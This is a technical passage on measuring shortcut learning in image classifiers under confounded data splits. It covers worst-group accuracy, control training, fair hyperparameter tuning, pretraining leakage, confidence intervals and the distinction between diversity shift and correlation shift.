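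A model that guesses has a gap of zero, so a zero gap does not show that a model is good. A guessing model would also meet the criterion in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that a successful method should perform consistently on the original, balanced and inverted test sets. If 95%, 50% and 5% of the scans in these sets were aligned, a guessing model would score 50% on all three and Model 1 would score 75% on all three. Model 2 would score 96%, 75% and 54%.

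Worst-group accuracy tends to underestimate a model's true accuracy on its worst group, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 75% in every cell, its measured accuracy on 100 examples per cell has a standard error of 4.3 points, and the lowest of four such results averages about 70.5%. With 100 cells, as in the coloured digits, the lowest averages roughly 64%. Benchmarks with different numbers of cells therefore need different thresholds for poor worst-group accuracy.

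The worst cell can also differ between methods. A new method might raise Model 2's accuracy on sick patients from South from 40% to 70% but lower it on healthy patients from North from 64% to 60%. Worst-group accuracy would then rise by only 20 points, because healthy patients from North would now be the worst cell, although accuracy on sick patients from South would have risen by 30. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) therefore also reports *minority-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the cell with the fewest training examples, which is the same cell for every method.

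Even an average and a worst-group score together may not show how accuracy varies across the cells. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models with an average accuracy of about 50% over four cells and a worst-group accuracy of almost 0%, and interprets this as near-perfect accuracy on aligned examples and complete failure on conflicting ones. Accuracies of 67%, 67%, 67% and 0% would give the same two scores, so the designer should publish all four accuracies. These must be measured on test data, because the models in that study often memorised the conflicting training examples and classified them perfectly.

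### Unequal cells and tests without aligned examples

An average over unequal cells mostly reflects the largest ones. Vitry and colleagues' CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 9,767 non-blond women. A model that classified all of these women correctly and all of these men incorrectly would have a combined accuracy of 98.2% on the two cells. A new method that got half of the men right but lost one percentage point on the women would gain 90 correct answers and lose about 98. Combined accuracy would fall slightly, despite a 50-point improvement in the cell that the benchmark is meant to test.

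*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger models had a lower average error after standard training, but their worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and at about 44% on Waterbirds. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the larger models were better at the task in general.

Averaging the cell accuracies with equal weights removes the effect of cell size. *Out of Spuriousity* subtracts this kind of balanced accuracy from accuracy on the official test set and treats a small difference as a sign of equal treatment. But the difference is zero for every model if the official test set is already balanced, as it is for Models 1 and 2.

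Some benchmarks leave out the aligned examples. Biased FFHQ, for example, tests only on young men and old women, so a model cannot inflate its score by using gender to classify the easy images. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, standard training scored 54.5% on this test and their own method scored 63.7%. If both had also classified every aligned image correctly, a balanced test would have raised their scores to 77.3% and 81.9% and halved the gap between them.

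However, accuracy on the conflicting images alone doesn't show how well a model does on the aligned ones. A score of 54.5% could come from a model that gets every aligned image right or from one that guesses throughout. Gender also predicts age perfectly in the conflicting-only test, with the link reversed, so a model that called all men young and all women old would score 100%. A method that gave the rare training examples far too much weight could push a model towards this reversed rule and appear to improve it. Reporting aligned and conflicting accuracy side by side avoids both problems without letting the easy images inflate the score.

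### Counting answers that follow the domain

With more than two classes, a wrong answer no longer has to match the domain, so the shortcut-following rate adds information beyond accuracy. The designer can calculate it by scoring the same predictions twice, once against the class labels and once against the labels the domain suggests. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend this to find out which cue a model has learned. The model should score highly for that cue and close to guessing for the others.

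If a model scores poorly against both sets of labels, it may have learned nothing or be using a cue that nobody has labelled. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a case on face images where models had 100% accuracy on aligned examples, but none of the three labelled cues fully accounted for that accuracy.

Some answers will match the domain by chance. If there are k classes, the domain is associated with one of them, and errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the expected rate of chance matches is (1 − C)/(k − 1). Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide data for this comparison in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They gave each of ten handwritten digits its own texture and varied how often digit and texture matched in training. They then trained simple classifiers on the fixed features of ten image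 representations, including those of several pretrained networks. The last column is calculated from the formula, and all figures are percentages.

| Training images with the matching texture | Test with the training link | Conflicting test, correct | Conflicting test, follows texture | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no link) | 61.7 | 58.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 86.1 | 50.5 | 17.4 | 5.5 |
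| 75% | 91.2 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 98.7 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 11.1 |

Without a link, the classifiers made many errors, but the share that followed the texture was barely above chance. With the link at 75%, that share was more than four times the chance level, which is much clearer evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy alone.

Park and colleagues also calculate a combined score, which adds the error rate on conflicting examples, the shortcut-following rate and a measure of how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. An answer that follows the texture counts in both of the first two terms. Park and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and do not base their conclusions on the score.

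Ratios can also hide how rarely a model recognises either cue. A well-known test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and reports shape bias as n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s and n_t are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that answers with the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%, even though the first model hardly recognises either.

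They also warn against limiting the possible answers to a few preselected classes. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" but only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, the model is scored on which of those two it ranks higher, though it would have answered neither. For a set of standard image networks, the limit raised the average share of shape answers from 4% to 20% and of texture answers from 21% to 30%. From these averages, shape bias would rise from 16% to 40% with no change to the networks. The shortcut-following rate should therefore use the model's first choice among all the classes it was trained on.

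### Comparing with the same model trained on unconfounded data

Low accuracy on conflicting examples doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut. South's sick patients might have smaller tumours that are harder to see, or the training set might be too small for the model to learn to recognise the disease at all. The control described for the phone split trains the same model on an equally large unconfounded set and gives it the same test. This can separate the explanations, as three invented cases show. Each entry gives aligned accuracy, then conflicting accuracy, in per cent.

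| Explanation | Trained on confounded data | Trained on unconfounded data | Effect of the link on conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the hospital | 98 / 52 | 76 / 74 | −22 points |
| The conflicting cells are harder | 92 / 52 | 90 / 54 | −2 points |
| The task is too hard or the data too few | 55 / 52 | 54 / 53 | −1 point |

Accuracy on conflicting examples after confounded training is 52% in all three cases, so readers could not tell the cases apart from this number alone. In the second case, even the 40-point gap would be misleading, because almost all of it remains when the model has no shortcut to learn. If the control also has a gap, the designer should subtract it from the confounded model's gap.

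Park and colleagues' experiment includes such a control, since they used the same underlying digits at every strength of the link between digit and texture. The classifiers trained without a link got 58.9% of the conflicting images right, so the link did not cause 41.1 points of the error. Training with the complete link caused the further fall to 0.5%.

Part of the difference may come from unfamiliar combinations rather than the link, and the single-hospital control described earlier can measure that part. Removing the misleading cue from the test images gives more evidence. In a similar experiment with photographs of objects, Park and colleagues' classifiers scored 11.4% on conflicting images after training with a complete link. With the texture removed, they scored 35.6%, compared with 65.9% for classifiers trained without a link. The misleading texture therefore kept the classifiers trained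 with the link from recognising some objects they could otherwise identify, but these classifiers had also either learned less about the objects or come to depend on a texture being present.

#### Equal sizes in practice

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues ran this control on three datasets in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). For chest X-rays, both training sets had 10,000 images. The unconfounded set had 2,500 for each combination of sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), while the confounded set had 4,975 for each aligned combination and 25 for each conflicting one. They tested both models on the same balanced set.

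They could not match the training set sizes exactly on the other two datasets. CelebA had only 1,374 images of blond men available for training, so the unconfounded set had 8,874 images and the confounded set had 10,000. For brain scans, the unconfounded set had 1,289 scans and the confounded set had 1,347. Worst-group accuracy was lower after confounded training on all three datasets, and a shortage of data cannot explain this because the confounded sets were at least as large. However, the conflicting examples in the confounded brain-scan set came from only six people, so that result depends on very few individuals.

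Achara and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could predict a person's sex from the trained networks' features. For one network on CelebA, the AUROC was 0.982 after confounded training and 0.972 after balanced training, even though worst-group accuracy differed greatly between the two. As with the pathology models, being able to predict the domain from a model's features doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

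#### When an unconfounded set is not available

A designer with too few conflicting examples for a balanced training set can reweight the existing one. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare a standard model with one trained on the same data but with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its cell. Their statistic is

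K = log [ P(correct labels of the worst cell | reweighted model) / P(the same labels | standard model) ].

A positive K means that the reweighted model fits the worst cell better, which suggests that the link caused some of the difficulty. K was 2.39 on CelebA but −0.47 on the image benchmark NICO++. Even the best of 22 methods had a worst-group accuracy of only 37.78% on NICO++, so a low worst-group score there is weak evidence of a shortcut. But reweighting adds no new images, so if the worst cell has only a handful of examples, the reweighted model can memorise them, which can make K low even if the standard model uses the shortcut.

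If the designer suspects that one cell is harder for a particular reason, such as smaller tumours, they can weight the test examples so that tumour sizes have the same distribution in every cell. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) proposes this kind of adjustment for comparing groups of patients, but warns that the result can mislead when the model fits the data poorly, because the remaining differences may come from errors that a better model would not make.

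### Scores for many identities

When each class is a person, a model gives every recording one score per person. Top-1 accuracy compares the scores within each recording, while two other measures use one person's scores across recordings. *Average AUC* is the AUROC for telling a person's recordings from everybody else's, averaged over people. The *mean error rate* is (FAR + FRR)/2, where FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates at a chosen threshold, both averaged over people.

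Liang and colleagues chose these two because each person has far more negative examples than positive ones. With 211 equally frequent people, a system that rejected every recording would be right 99.5% of the time, but its mean error rate would be 50%.

The measures can differ widely on a confounded split. The earlier example of twenty people with two phone systems shows this if we test on the swapped cells and assume that gait is distinctive enough to identify everyone.

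| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Average AUC | Mean error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gait perfectly and ignores the phone | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Has learned nothing | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Matches the phone first, then gait; low threshold | 0% | 47% | 26% |
| The same model; high threshold | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Uses gait perfectly, but person 7's score is always highest | 5% | 100% | 2.5% |

The 47% comes from comparing person 1's Android recordings with the test recordings of the other nineteen people. The nine others in group A are also on Android in the test, and the model's score for person 1 ranks their recordings below person 1's own because their gait differs. The ten people in group B are on iPhones, which person 1 used in training, so their recordings rank higher than person 1's own. The AUC is therefore 9/19, close to the 50% expected from a model that has learned nothing. This model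 has learned everyone's gait, but the phone always outweighs gait in its scores.

The model's mean error rate depends on the threshold. At a low threshold, the model accepts person 1 but also the ten people on iPhones, which gives (10/19 + 0)/2 = 26%. At a high threshold, it still accepts those ten but rejects person 1, which gives (10/19 + 1)/2 = 76%. A paper that reports this measure should state how it set the threshold and on which data.

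In the last row, each person's score separates that person from everybody else, so the AUC is 100%. But the scores of different people are not on the same scale, and person 7's score is always the highest.

If the application only needs yes-or-no decisions, the designer can test for the shortcut by calculating AUC twice, once against other people on the same phone system and once against people on the other system. The model that matches the phone first would score 100% and 0%, while a model that ignored the phone would score about the same both times.

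### The area under the accuracy curve

Carretero and colleagues summarise accuracy at rising values of V as an area (AUCC). This area combines a model's accuracy with its stability, so very different models can get the same score. The table lists each model's balanced accuracy at five values of V, always measured on an uncorrelated test set with two classes.

| Model | V = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Area |
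|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70 |
| Falling evenly | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70 |
| Collapsing at the end | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 85 |

The second model's area is (90 + 2·80 + 2·70 + 2·60 + 50)/8 = 70, the same as the first model's, even though the link has no effect on the first model and reduces the second to guessing at V = 1. The third model also ends up guessing at V = 1, but that value has a weight of only one eighth, so the third model's area is higher than that of a model that stays at 84% throughout.

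The relative loss that Grisi and colleagues use separates the first two models. At V = 1, the flat model has lost none of its above-chance accuracy and the falling model has lost all of it. However, a model that stays at 55% also loses nothing, so this measure doesn't show how accurate a model is.

The falling model is better when V in the training data is below 0.5, and the flat model is better when V is above 0.5. A hospital network that knows how strongly diagnosis and hospital are linked in its own data can use the curve to choose between them. It can't do this from the area alone, so papers should report the accuracy at each V alongside any summary.

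## Tuning and comparing methods fairly

Researchers usually train a method many times with different *hyperparameters* (settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate) and keep the version that scores best on held-out validation data. This is called *model selection*. If the validation data have the same confounding as the training data, model selection tends to pick a model that uses the confounder as a shortcut.

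Suppose 95% of the validation scans are aligned, and two candidate models have these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | Validation score, 95% aligned | Validation score, 50% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the hospital | 98 | 52 | 95.7 | 75 |
| Relies mostly on the illness | 90 | 88 | 89.9 | 89 |

The first model scores almost six points higher than the second on the usual validation data but 14 points lower on balanced data. It is 8 points better on aligned scans and 36 points worse on conflicting ones, so the two would tie if 82% of the scans were aligned. Above that share, a larger validation set only makes researchers more likely to choose the wrong model.

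The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used standard training on tissue images from two hospitals, with 98% of the examples aligned. The resulting model had 99.0% validation accuracy but scored 55.3% on a balanced test.

Giving each cell equal weight in the validation score corrects the bias but needs enough conflicting examples. In that study, the validation sets had 200 images, with only two in each conflicting cell, so one of those images could change the four-cell average by 12.5 points. On artificial images of squares, one correction method scored 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with labels inferred by clustering, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. The study attributes such improvements mainly to the tiny validation cells.

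Even with larger cells, the best validation score can be partly due to luck. If 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 50% on a cell with 50 validation images, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 66%. The published score therefore has to come from data that wasn't used to choose the setting.

### What each kind of validation data gives away

| Validation data | Extra information for the method | Main difficulty |
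|---|---|---|
| Random part of the training data, average accuracy | none | favours the shortcut |
| The same data, with equal weight for each cell | group labels for tuning | needs enough conflicting examples |
| A held-out training domain | domain labels | the shortcut may work there too |
| A small balanced set | group labels and more examples of rare combinations | chance has a large effect |
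| Data from the test distribution | how class and domain are related in the test | no longer a test on unknown conditions |

Holding out a domain does not work in the diagonal hospital dataset, because leaving out North would leave only healthy patients for training. Validating on a reversed two-class set can favour a model that has learned the reversed rule. Liang and colleagues took their validation examples from the test cells, so their scores belong in the last row.

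When a split of people is fully confounded, the designer can tune on people left out of it. For example, six of the twenty phone users could form a small confounded split, with three people's training recordings coming from each system and their test recordings from the other. The designer would choose settings on these six, then train and test on the remaining fourteen. This gives the method the information that the phone system is the confounded attribute, but no information about the test subjects' swapped recordings. Settings that suit six people may not be ideal for fourteen, so the tuning split should resemble the main one as closely as possible.

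### DomainBed and equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined how much of the field's apparent progress came from unequal tuning. Some researchers did not report how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed with nine methods (including standard training) and seven image datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method for each test domain and compared three ways of choosing among them.

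The table shows accuracy in per cent. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training environment.

| Validation data | Standard training, all collections | Best method, all collections | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
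| Test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

With equal tuning, no method beat standard training by more than one point on average. However, this result is weak evidence about shortcuts because the domain probably carries no information about how images relate to labels in any collection except Colored MNIST, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note.

On Colored MNIST, the choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. IRM was no better than standard training when tuned on the training domains, but 12 points better when tuned on the test domain.

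The 52.0% is an average over three tests, each with a different environment held out. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, as in the earlier example. Only holding out the third environment gives a confounded split, and a model that uses colour scores 10% on it. In the other two tests, the training environments link colour and label in opposite directions, so standard training should learn shape and score about 75%. The average would be (10 + 75 + 75)/3 = 53%, close to the published figure. A model could therefore score about 52% on average while relying completely on colour in the only test that can reveal it.

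Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that every method come with its own rule for model selection, and that papers label any results tuned on test data. They allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain and no early stopping based on it.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, pointed out that test data can still influence tuning indirectly, because researchers may narrow the range of settings after seeing earlier test results. They suggest testing each trained model on several domains, so that the same settings have to suit them all. On three domains of the image benchmark NICO++, tuning on test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain could have its own settings, and by 0.72 points when all three shared them. On the other three domains, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

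### Methods with unequal information

Two methods can have the same tuning budget and still receive very different help. *NeuronTune* (2025) divides methods into supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, depending on how much they are told about the spurious link. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, distinguish full, partial and no group labels during training. (A group here is a cell, such as blond men.)

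Methods that train without group labels may still use them for tuning. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), the final model for every method, including those that train without group labels, is the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. This treats the methods alike, but it doesn't show how well any of them would work for someone who has no group labels.

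In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much these labels help. They compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI (the sentence-pair task) and CivilComments, which asks whether an online comment is toxic. They tried 50 random settings for each method on each dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of the methods, averaged over the datasets. The last column is calculated from the drops they report.

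| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice: trains again with more weight on the first model's errors | no | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Sampling the classes equally often | no | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Cutting every cell to the size of the smallest | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO: gives more weight to cells with high error | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

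Group labels in the validation set improved standard training by 15.6 points. Switching to group DRO, which also uses group labels in training, added only another 7.0 points. Standard training with validation group labels also beat group DRO without them (73.5% against 65.6%). A paper that uses validation group labels to tune its own method but tunes the baseline on average accuracy could therefore report a large improvement that comes entirely from tuning.

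The ranking also changes between the columns. Group DRO is best when tuning uses group labels, but cutting the cells to equal size is best when it does not.

#### Simple balancing as a baseline

Cutting every cell to the size of the smallest is a useful baseline because it requires no new training method. On Waterbirds, where the smallest cell has 56 images, it leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO and 85.5% for standard training on all the images. On CelebA, it left 5,548 images and gave 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for group DRO.

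On MultiNLI, however, group DRO reached 78.0% and the balanced subset only 68.9%. Negation words occur in about 7% of the training examples, so the spurious link affects only a small part of the data, yet balancing discards over 95% of the examples to remove it. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that simple balancing may work only when such a link covers most of the data.

Newer results also show that a balanced subset can be hard to beat. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proposes a way to choose a tenth of the training data without using group labels, and compares it with random subsets of the same size, including ones balanced by group. Each entry is worst-group accuracy in per cent after training on the subset.

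| Subset | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Random, balanced by group | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The balanced subsets did about as well as the new method on two of the four collections. Their lower score on the digits is uncertain, since it varied by about 14 points across only three runs. But the new method needs no group labels, so matching the balanced subsets, which do need them, is a good result. The comparison is informative only because the table states which methods had the labels.

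Many of the other scores in the paper are copied from earlier publications. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) does the same and describes it as a way to ensure a fair comparison. Copied baselines can mislead, as with the coloured digits. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the results Fazla and Hashemi copied, but 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. A new method with 89% would therefore appear worse or better than Group DRO depending on which figure was used.

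#### Help that a table can miss

Some methods see unlabelled examples of the test condition during training. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained on three cells of CelebA and tested on the fourth, with 1,387 unlabelled images from the test cell available for training. Their method scored 85.0% when they tuned it on a few labelled examples from the test cell and 76.0% when they tuned it without them. Group DRO scored 63.0% with no data from the test cell and 89.3% with labelled data from it. Access to data from the test cell therefore changed a method's score by up to 26 points.

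This test condition is a single cell, so a model could raise its score just by giving that cell's answer more often. Accuracy on the other three cells therefore matters too.

A column headed "group labels in validation" can also include methods that use the labels to train part of a model, as well as those that use them only to choose between finished models. Deep feature reweighting, for example, retrains a network's last layer on group-balanced data, but Fazla and Hashemi's table lists it as using group information only in validation.

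A method can also get help from another model. The most consistently successful method in the *Reproducibility study* was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images and has a teacher label them. It needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unconfounded data, standing in for a human expert. This setup is realistic if an expert is available, but the other methods had no such teacher.

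Giving every method the same data can also put one at a disadvantage. To avoid giving deep feature reweighting extra images, the same study retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen, eight per cell. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing left to learn. The method did much better on images of ovarian follicles, where it had 372 images for retraining. It would be worth reporting the method's scores with both the shared data and a separate balanced set, since they measure different things.

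### Test conditions in the pretraining data

A pretrained model may have already learned the combinations that a split leaves out, as Kempf and colleagues' web-trained models had with sketches. A method can then score well by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, even if the model learns little from the confounded training data.

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared training only the last layer, which keeps the pretrained features unchanged, with training the whole network. PACS and OfficeHome are image collections whose domains are visual styles, and the scores are percentage accuracy on unseen styles.

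| Pretraining | Test | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | PACS photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet with labels | PACS sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet with labels | OfficeHome average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Without labels (MoCo-v2) | OfficeHome average | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Training the whole network added nothing on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but added 31 points on sketches, which do not. Yu and colleagues conclude that information about the test domains leaks through labelled pretraining. They recommend comparing methods with networks pretrained without labels or trained from scratch, and they published new rankings of ten methods on that basis.

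The pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it. Training the whole network can also damage useful features, and features learned without labels may be harder to use with a single layer. A ranking that stays the same under both kinds of pretraining is better evidence than a ranking from only one.

For models trained on web data, removing near-copies of the test images isn't enough to test domain generalisation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) retrained CLIP without the images that closely resembled those in common test sets. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) attributes CLIP's strong results on sketches and similar images largely to examples of those domains in its training data. These findings are compatible because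 a model can learn what sketches look like from sketches that resemble none of the test images.

Newly recorded test data have the same limitation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, tested forecasting models on data from after the models' release. The pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best one had 28% less error than the best classical method. Page views also made up most of the pretraining data of one model family, TimesFM. TimesFM's average rank was 0.53 places better than a rival family's on page views, but only 0.09 places better on other data. This suggests that familiarity with page views helped TimesFM, though the families may differ in other ways that affect their results on page views. In the phone example, new recordings would ensure that a model had not memorised the test data, but it could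 still be familiar with both phone systems.

Researchers often can't inspect the pretraining data, but they can measure what the pretrained model can already do. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP matched each test image with its correct class name before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost perfect on images with a close match and could be near zero on those with a poor one. Recent methods did no better than older ones on the poor matches. Some of these images may be unclear or mislabelled, which would make them hard for any method.

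The designer of a confounded split can score the pretrained model on every cell before training it further. If the model already recognises 80% of sick patients from South, a final score of 82% there is weak evidence of what the method learned from the split.

### How large a difference has to be

The rarest cell usually has the fewest test images, so its score is the least certain. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is 3.7 points and the 95% interval is ±7.3 points (1.96 × 3.7).

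Two methods tested on the same images allow a more precise comparison. Let n be the number of test images, b the number that only the new method classifies correctly and c the number that only the old one does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Suppose the old method gets 90 of the 180 images right and the new one 99, a gain of 5 percentage points. If only the new method is right on 12 images and only the old method is right on 3, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 9 points. If those counts are 36 and 27, the interval is about −4 to 14 points, so the new method might be worse. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers need published predictions for each image to calculate the interval.

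#### People and recordings

These calculations assume independent examples, and recordings of the same person are not independent. If each person has m recordings and the correlation between the results of two recordings of one person is ρ, then N recordings are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to the swapped phone test, with an accuracy of 50% and an assumed ρ of 0.5.

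| People | Recordings per person | Total | Equivalent independent recordings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 38 | ±16 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 | ±11 points |

Treating the first 200 recordings as independent would give an interval of ±7 points. Doubling the recordings per person barely narrows the interval, while doubling the number of people narrows it by almost a third. The designer can calculate the interval without knowing ρ by drawing people at random with replacement, keeping all the recordings of each person drawn, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

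#### Seeds, settings and subject groups

Many papers average scores over several random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of the training data. When the data are split by person, how people are assigned to groups can matter more. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points between assignments and 2 points between seeds. Twenty seeds on one assignment appear to give a standard error of 2/√20 = 0.4 points, but this leaves out the variation between assignments. Ten assignments with two seeds each also take 20 runs, and give a standard error of √(6²/10 + 2²/20) = 1.9 points, which includes both sources of variation. Every method should be run on the same assignments so that scores can be paired by assignment when comparing methods.

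Results also depend on luck in tuning. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, the five best settings for sampling the classes equally had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%, so a smaller search could easily have missed the best one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accounted for this by repeating their whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. That required training 45,900 networks, but a comparison of two or three methods on one split can follow the same principle with far less computation.

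### What a paper should report

- The number of examples and people in every cell of the training, validation and test data, and how people were assigned to groups.
- The data and score used for model selection, the range of settings, and the number tried for each method.
- Whether each method had domain labels, group labels (for training, tuning or both), examples of the test condition, targeted augmentation or help from another model.
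- The pretrained model, what is known about its training data, and its accuracy in each cell before further training.
- Results for standard training and a group-balanced subset, using the same data, pretrained model and tuning budget as the new method.
- Accuracy in every cell after confounded training and after training on the unconfounded control set.
- Intervals based on people rather than recordings, with the variation between assignments and between seeds shown separately.
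- The prediction for every test example, with its cell and an anonymous person number.

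## How far a result on one confounded split carries over

Suppose a method passes a well-built test by diagnosing patients from the North and South hospitals equally well, although its training data linked diagnosis and hospital. The test doesn't show whether the method will ignore other misleading cues, such as the scanner model, or whether it will work in a third hospital. The best guide to both is how well results on one kind of test have predicted results on others.

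### New inputs and changed links

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In *diversity shift*, some features occur in only one set, as when the test images come from a new hospital. In *correlation shift*, the same features occur in both sets but go with different labels, as in a confounded split.

Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, with frequency p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. S contains the values of z that occur in only one set, and T those that occur in both. For features with separate values, such as hospitals, the two measures are

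D_div = ½ Σ_S |p(z) − q(z)|

D_cor = ½ Σ_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|.

Both range from 0 to 1. The table applies them to two training hospitals of equal size, North and South, where 95% of patients are sick at North and 5% at South. Half of the test patients are sick in every case.

| Test data | D_div | D_cor |
|---|---|---|
| North and South, link reversed | 0 | 0.90 |
| North and South, no link | 0 | 0.45 |
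| A new hospital only | 1 | 0 |
| Half from the new hospital, half from North and South with no link | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Real images do not come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict from an image and its label whether the example belongs to the training or the test data. They then estimate how often the network's features occur in each set and apply the integral versions of the formulas.

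They checked the procedure on coloured digits with a colour–label setting of 0.1 in training and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 in testing. The estimated correlation shifts were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, respectively. If the settings are the shares of images whose colour matches the label, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimates are in the right order but the nonzero ones are somewhat low.

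Most existing collections had almost only one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues then compared 16 methods on four collections with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. The table shows the percentage accuracy of seven of these methods.

| Method | Diversity shift, average of four | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
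| RSC: mutes the features a network relies on most | 71.1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| SagNet: makes a network less sensitive to image style | 70.4 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| MMD: makes features similar across domains | 69.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| VREx: evens out the error across training environments | 70.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 68.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |

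Ye and colleagues gave each method a point for every collection on which it beat standard training by more than the standard error, and subtracted one for every collection on which it did worse by more than that. RSC, MMD and SagNet scored above zero under diversity shift and below zero under correlation shift, while VREx and Group DRO did the reverse. No method scored above zero under both, so a good result in a new hospital is poor evidence that a method resists shortcuts, and vice versa.

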